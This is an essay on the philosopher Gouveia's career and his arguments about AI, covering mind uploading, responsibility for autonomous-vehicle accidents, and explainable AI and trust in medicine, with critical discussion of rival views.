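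The fifth conference was in Zagreb in June 2026. PhilEvents' *5th International Conference on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (5ICEAI)* lists the universities of Porto and Zagreb as organisers. Luka Perušić of the University of Zagreb had been on the committee the year before. The keynote speakers in the February announcement, Gouveia (2026), in *[Newsletter RTAIM] 25th RTAIM Online Seminar*, included the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, the philosopher Emily Sullivan and Lash.

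The Catholic University of Croatia's *Postdoctoral Researcher Poslon at the International Conference* (2026) confirms that this conference took place on 24–26 June, with MLAG as one of three organisers. Luka Poslon, from that university, and Johannes Gebert gave a paper at the conference on kidney medicine, a field in which doctors often have to decide under great uncertainty. They argued that even a very accurate system should support doctors' judgement without replacing it, and that doctors need to see how it reaches its predictions.

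Gouveia has also brought AI into his older conference series on the philosophy of mind. The fifth conference, in May 2025, had "Natural and Artificial Intelligence" in its title, according to PhilEvents' *5th International Conference on Philosophy of Mind*. The organisers made AI the central topic of the sixth, on 4–8 May 2026. PhilEvents' *6th International Conference on Philosophy of Mind* lists questions such as whether language models understand what they write or only simulate understanding, and how relying on AI tools changes people's memory and attention. The planned keynote speakers included Anil Seth, Paul Thagard and Ângela Leite, Gouveia's co-author on the survey of philosophers and neuroscientists.

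He also helps organise smaller meetings. In September 2025 he and Maria Luiza Iennaco ran a one-day workshop in Porto on AI and enactivism, the view that minds arise from what living bodies do in their surroundings. The programme in Instituto de Filosofia's *Workshop "(En)Active Minds and AI"* (2025) includes a talk on conversations with AI that drift towards delusion and another on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment meant to show that running a program is not enough for understanding.

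Gouveia planned a free one-day workshop on the ethics and politics of AI for 2 July 2026. *Call for Abstracts* (Gouveia, 2026) lists the keynote speakers as Chiara Cordelli, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, and Radu Uszkai, who had appeared in Gouveia's 2020 documentary. The topics ranged from democracy and surveillance to the environmental costs of AI. Gouveia circulated the call only two weeks before the workshop. The evidence for this workshop and the May conference comes from the announcements, which show what he planned but not who attended.

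### Two books on AI ethics

The February newsletter also offered two books for pre-order. The larger one, *The Palgrave Handbook on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has come out, with Gouveia as sole editor. It is an 898-page hardback with a publication date of 8 May. Its contributors cover algorithmic bias, privacy, responsibility, human rights and democracy, as well as particular fields such as health care, law, finance and art. The accompanying biography credits him with 16 academic books but dates *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* a year too early and *Philosophy and Neuroscience* two years too early.

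The handbook's opening chapter, *Re-aligning value alignment* (2026), went online a week before the hardback. Value alignment means getting AI systems to act in line with human values. The chapter argues that developers build systems for limited moral settings, while laws such as the EU's AI Act aim at AI that serves people in a much fuller sense. To close the gap, it proposes that designers and regulators first ask what moral values are and how to express them formally, and that they involve the public in answering these questions. The diagnosis is reasonable, but regulators would still have a lot to work out before they could test a product against it.

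The status of *AI Ethics Explored: A Multidisciplinary Approach*, which Gouveia edited for Bloomsbury, is less clear. The University of Hertfordshire has two records of the book's second chapter, *Finding the Lost* (2026). One lists it as in press, dated 17 September 2026. The other lists it as published on 1 January 2026, which can hardly be right if Gouveia was still announcing the book as forthcoming in February. The September date is more plausible and may be the planned publication date, but it doesn't prove that the book appeared then.

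The chapter argues that human forms of trust, knowledge and wisdom will survive alongside forms spread across people and machines, but that the latter will probably prevail because AI is everywhere and tends to replace what people do. It therefore recommends that policymakers act before this happens instead of relying only on value alignment.

The Bloomsbury book is easy to confuse with another multidisciplinary collection on AI that Gouveia edited for Ethics Press. The practical half of the Ethics Press collection covers machine translation of literature, the maintenance of autonomous systems, brain–machine interfaces and AI governance in China.

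### Honours and present position

As a student at Minho, Gouveia won excellence scholarships in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In 2015 he also won first prize in a Catholic University essay competition on what war is.

In 2023 the Faculty of Medicine of Andrés Bello University in Viña del Mar, Chile, made him an honorary professor. According to his 2025 biography, this happened in June, and Roger Penrose holds the same title. Gouveia spoke at the faculty and at a hospital in nearby Valparaíso that month. Organisers of his talks sometimes call him "Professor Gouveia", but his job at Porto is a research post. The link with Chile continued in February 2026, when Ricardo Ramírez-Barrantes of Andrés Bello gave the 25th rTAIM seminar, on computer vision in cancer diagnosis.

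He then took up a visiting fellowship in Palermo in 2024. In late 2026 his main post is still at Porto, where he is a research fellow of MLAG and the six-year project has about two and a half years left.

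## His arguments about artificial intelligence, 2016 to 2026

Gouveia's earliest arguments about AI concerned consciousness. In February 2016, three months into his doctorate, he gave a talk at MLAG called "Mind-Uploading: the Problem of Consciousness 2.0". He and Diana Neiva then wrote a chapter on the subject for the 2017 volume on the philosophy of mind. He turned to responsibility in 2019 and, from 2022, to trust in medicine.

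### Uploaded minds and simulated worlds

To upload a mind, engineers would have to scan a brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. An article from IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, describes a debate between David Chalmers and Massimo Pigliucci, and separates the question of whether the copy would be conscious from whether it would be the same person. Chalmers thinks a copy with the right organisation would be conscious. He argues that if surgeons replaced your neurons one by one with chips that did the same job, it would be hard to say when your experience would fade. Pigliucci answers that consciousness may be a biological process like photosynthesis, which a computer can simulate without making any sugar.

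The title of Gouveia and Neiva's chapter, "The Problem of Consciousness on the Mind Uploading Hypothesis", emphasizes the question of whether an uploaded copy would be conscious. The view Gouveia later defended in his thesis gives some reason to doubt that it would be. If felt experience depends on the timing of brain activity and on how that activity aligns with the body and the world, a copy of the brain's wiring alone might lack it. But engineers could try to copy the timing too and give the upload a simulated body, so this view makes uploading harder without ruling it out.

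He first spoke on the simulation question in Coimbra in November 2016, under the title "Are we living in a virtual simulation? Maybe!" His 2020 chapter asks whether we *really* are. The modern debate comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. As *The Simulation Argument FAQ* sets it out, at least one of three things is true: humans will very probably die out before they become "posthuman", posthuman civilisations hardly ever simulate their ancestors, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. The reasoning is mostly arithmetic. Let p be the share of civilisations like ours that reach the posthuman stage, and N the average number of ancestor simulations that each of those runs. The share of people with experiences like ours who are simulated is then roughly

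pN / (pN + 1)

If one civilisation in a hundred gets there and each runs a million simulations, pN is 10,000 and the share is 99.99%.

The arithmetic only applies to us if simulated people are conscious, and the uploading debate is about the same question. Gouveia thinks machines may never be conscious. If they can't be, simulated ancestors feel nothing, so anyone who feels something knows they aren't one.

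### Who answers for an accident

In November 2021 the Luxembourg newspaper *Contacto* interviewed Gouveia under a Portuguese headline about whose fault it is if an AI runs you over. According to Ciência Vitae, he had published two pieces on that problem in 2019: a chapter in Portuguese on the responsibility gap and an article in the *Revue Roumaine de Philosophie*, "A Defense of the Principle of Distributed Responsibility in Artificial Intelligence".

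A responsibility gap opens when an AI system causes harm and no person seems answerable for it. We normally blame people only for what they could control and could have known about. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) traces both conditions to Aristotle. A system that learns from data makes both harder to meet, because its designers may not be able to predict what it will do and its users may have no time to stop it. If only humans can be responsible, as Coeckelbergh assumes, blaming the machine does not close the gap.

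On a principle of distributed responsibility, the search for one culprit is the mistake. Suppose a driverless car hits a cyclist at dusk:

- The designers trained its vision system on very few pictures of cyclists in poor light.
- The manufacturer left out a second sensor to save money.
- The owner was reading her phone, although the manual told her to watch the road.
- The regulator approved the car after tests in daylight.

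None of them meant any harm, and the cyclist might have been fine if any one of them had acted differently, but the principle makes all four answerable.

Whether anyone is answerable in practice depends on how the four parties share responsibility. If each carries a quarter of the blame, each can point to the other three, and the cyclist has to pursue four parties who all say their part was small. It works better if each is fully answerable for their own lapse, which leaves more people responsible for the accident than usual. Courts can also let the victim claim all the money from one party, who then recovers what the others owe.

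The principle is harder to apply when nobody did anything wrong. If the designers used good data, the sensors were sound, the owner was watching and the tests were thorough, but the car still did something no one could have foreseen, there are no lapses to distribute. In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi proposes that everyone who contributed causally should by default bear full responsibility, regardless of intent, much as the law makes some companies pay for damage without proof of fault. This would compensate the cyclist and give every party a reason to prevent the next crash, but it wouldn't assign blame, so a family that wants to know who did wrong would still have no answer. Santoni de Sio (2021) treats the problem as several gaps with different causes, and proposes designing systems, including the people and institutions around them, so that they stay under "meaningful human control".

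Coeckelbergh adds that people responsible for a decision owe an explanation to those it affects. A doctor who follows a system whose workings she can't see may be willing to take responsibility for her decision but unable to explain it.

### The trust gap

Gouveia has made this problem the centre of his work at Porto. His fullest statement is *Crossing the Trust Gap in Medical AI* (2024), a 25-page article in *Philosophy and Technology* that he wrote with the Czech philosopher Jaroslav Malík. He presented the argument again in February 2025 at the HUN-REN Institute of Philosophy in Budapest. In outline, it runs:

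1. AI systems can help to read scans, make preliminary diagnoses and plan treatment more accurately and efficiently than doctors working without them.
2. Most of these systems are black boxes.
3. Because the system is more accurate, the doctor ought to rely on it, even though she can't explain its results.
4. Trust then suffers on two levels: between the patient and the doctor, and between the doctor and the medical process itself.
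5. In medicine without AI, people deal with such gaps by explaining. Their explanations are usually social, meaning that one person gives them to another, and abductive, meaning that they pick the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence.
6. An AI system that could explain itself in this way might therefore restore the trust.

Gouveia and Malík think the usual approach to explainable AI offers no real solution, and that designers should start from how doctors already explain things. They adopt the computer scientist Tim Miller's idea that a good explanation is contrastive, meaning that it explains why P happened instead of Q.

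Suppose a chest scan shows a small shadow on one lung, and an AI system classifies it as probably cancer. The doctor wants to know why it is cancer rather than an old scar from an infection. A useful answer would be that the shadow has an irregular edge and has grown since last year, whereas a scar would usually have stayed the same size. Cancer is the better hypothesis because it accounts for both facts and a scar accounts for neither, though a biopsy could still overturn it. The social part is the exchange with the patient, who needs less detail. The doctor might tell her that the spot has grown and that scars don't normally grow, and she might then ask whether anything else could make it grow.

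The article suggests that large language models could provide this ability, since they can hold such a conversation and may be able to reason abductively. In late 2026 the ability is no longer the most doubtful part of the proposal. It is harder to establish whether the model's explanation is about the patient's condition or about how the diagnostic program reached its output. A language model could explain very well why something in a patient's lung is cancer rather than a scar, even if the program that read the scan had output "cancer" on an entirely different basis.

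Gouveia could reply that if the doctor can check the edge and the growth on the lung scan for herself, she has good grounds for the diagnosis, wherever the suggestion came from. That seems right for this scan, but the reply is weaker where AI would help most, when the system picks up a pattern that no doctor can see.

### Is a reliable black box enough?

Many critics think that doctors don't need explanations from these systems at all. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* reports an example from this debate, that doctors gave aspirin for pain long before anyone understood how it works. They argue that a drug's use is justified by trials showing it to be safe and effective, and they see no reason to ask more of software.

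Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this the Validation View and sets out its case against explanations. Some tools colour the parts of a scan that mattered most to the output. But the colouring doesn't show *what* about those parts mattered, and the doctor will tend to assume it was whatever she would have noticed herself. Worse, an explanation produced after the fact may be plausible but have no causal connection to the output.

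Holm still favours explanation, at least for decisions that doctors and patients are supposed to make together. He borrows a case from Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch in which an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. When she asks why this would be better than the alternatives, being told that the system is very accurate gives her nothing to weigh against her own priorities. Holm responds to the worry about plausible stories by pointing out that the ideal gas law explains the behaviour of real gases even though it simplifies it, so a simplified model of an AI system might also explain how that system behaves.

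This is also the best defence of Gouveia's argument, which grants that the systems are accurate. Validation can reassure a doctor about the process, but it doesn't give her a reason to offer when her patient asks for one. So the Validation View answers one of his two levels of lost trust well and the other poorly. It is strongest when doctor and patient have little to discuss, and Holm accepts that proven accuracy may sometimes be enough.

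His two levels also leave out the hospital. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) adds institutions as a third party, alongside patients and doctors, that has to trust these systems, and institutions mostly need test results. Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, argues that explanations get doctors to engage with a tool, while validation should decide whether a health system deploys it. Kelly wants developers to make promises that others can check. For example, when a system gives diagnoses with 80% confidence, about 80% of them should be right. If its performance drifts from its level at approval, the hospital investigates, has it retrained or suspends it. This helps protect patients from a system that explains its wrong answers well, though they may never hear about these checks.

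Studies of whether explanations raise trust have had mixed results. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with higher trust, two found little or no effect and one was unclear. Gouveia's proposal is more specific, since he wants systems to reason as doctors do. In the experiment behind *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians saw an AI system's diagnoses of skin lesions along with the features supporting them. When they agreed with a diagnosis, they trusted it only slightly more if the system's reasons overlapped with their own. The correlation was 0.087, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation. That is discouraging for the idea that shared reasons build trust, but the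 clinicians couldn't ask the system anything, so the experiment didn't test the social half of his remedy.

### Another meaning of "abductive"

Computer scientists also write about abductive explanations in medicine, and they mean something else. Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, use the term for a minimal set of a patient's features that guarantees the system's output. If Δ is the system and x the patient, a set E of x's features is an abductive explanation when

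Δ(x′) = Δ(x) for every possible patient x′ who has all the features in E

and no smaller part of E would do. There is no guessing at the best hypothesis here. The guarantee is a matter of logic.

A crude program might output "cancer" if a shadow is irregular and has grown, or if the scan carries the label of a cancer clinic. For a patient with an irregular, growing shadow and no label, those two features explain the output. Her age and smoking history are not part of the explanation, because changing them would not change the output. If another patient has a smooth, stable shadow but her scan carries the label, the label alone is the explanation. It fully accounts for the output but has nothing to do with her lung, and it would not be an explanation in Gouveia's sense.

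Gouveia's kind of explanation makes medical sense but isn't guaranteed to be faithful to the program. Sonna and Grastien compare it with formal explanations, which are faithful to the program even if the program makes no medical sense. They start from "critical" symptoms, which are enough by themselves for doctors to make a diagnosis, and search for a formal explanation of the program's output that leaves the critical symptom out. If they find one, they count the case as misaligned, even when the diagnosis is correct. They apply this method to data on breast cancer, heart disease and mental health.

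The test is useful for catching something like the clinic label, but it is too strict. A system that had the critical symptom and a second, equally good set of grounds would fail it, although most doctors would welcome the extra evidence. The definition also assumes yes-or-no features, which suit a list of symptoms better than the raw pixels of a scan.

### Medicine before other uses

In his 2025 talk *Putting Health First*, Gouveia argues that developing medical AI should take priority over other uses of AI. He relies on effective altruism, the view that people should use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can with limited resources. He had lectured on effective altruism in Lisbon in 2021 and Porto in 2022.

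Gouveia argues that medical AI can save lives and reduce suffering on a large scale, that the need is urgent, and that progress is possible. It could bring good care to people who have never had it and improve services in rich countries. He thinks autonomous vehicles, financial AI and e-commerce bring some benefits but lack the same immediacy and global importance. He concludes that putting resources into medical AI is morally required.

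He considers three objections: that medical AI is hard to put into practice, that effective altruism is a flawed framework, and that the money might be misallocated. He thinks none of them defeats the basic reason for the priority, which is our obligation to relieve urgent suffering when we can.

The objection about money is more serious than that reply suggests. Effective altruists usually ask how neglected a cause is, as well as how large and how tractable. Companies already invest heavily in medical AI, so an extra million euros might do more good if spent on malaria nets, or on software for diseases that mainly affect poor countries. That would support a much narrower priority than medical AI as a whole. The comparison with cars is also weak, because road crashes kill more than a million people a year and safer vehicles could prevent many of those deaths.

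This is also in some tension with the trust gap. In a district with no radiologist, the choice may be between an unexplained reading of a scan and no reading. Someone who puts saving lives first should probably take the unexplained reading, provided the system has done well in tests on similar patients. Gouveia could accept this and still want explanations wherever there is a doctor to discuss them, but explanations would then be an addition that health services make when they can afford to, rather than a condition for using the technology.

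Many effective altruists would also object that the most important work on AI is preventing a catastrophe. The rival uses of AI that he names don't include safety research.

### Public statements on risk

Most of what Gouveia has said about AI concerns systems that people already use or might soon use, and he has said little in public about extreme risk. His TEDx talk, "Art, sex, and medicine: 3 ethical dilemmas for AI", is probably the one his CV lists as "Steering AI's Ship", given at TEDxNOVA on 28 September 2023. He recommended the video to colleagues for introducing students to the ethics of AI. He was working on all three subjects at the time. That year he published a chapter on art and Alan Turing and gave three talks on the ethics of sex robots. He also gave a seminar in Buenos Aires on brain–machine interfaces, and a video of it is available through IIF, CONICET-SADAF's *Seminario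 IIF 2023* (2023).

The clearest exception is an interview of the same year in *Seguros & Cidadania*, the magazine of the Portuguese insurers' association. Its headline translates as "We may be facing the last creation of the human being". This resembles the mathematician I. J. Good's famous 1965 remark that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make. The phrase can mean that such machines will do all the inventing from then on, or that they will wipe out humanity. A headline is weak evidence for either view. No other publication on his CV has a title about superintelligence or human extinction.

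His guests have said far more than he has about the danger of AI. Roman Yampolskiy, for example, doubts that anyone could control a superintelligent system. Gouveia has invited Yampolskiy repeatedly, which suggests that he wants people to hear the argument, but not necessarily that he agrees with it. His doubt about conscious machines doesn't show what he thinks of the danger either, because a system could be very dangerous without being conscious.
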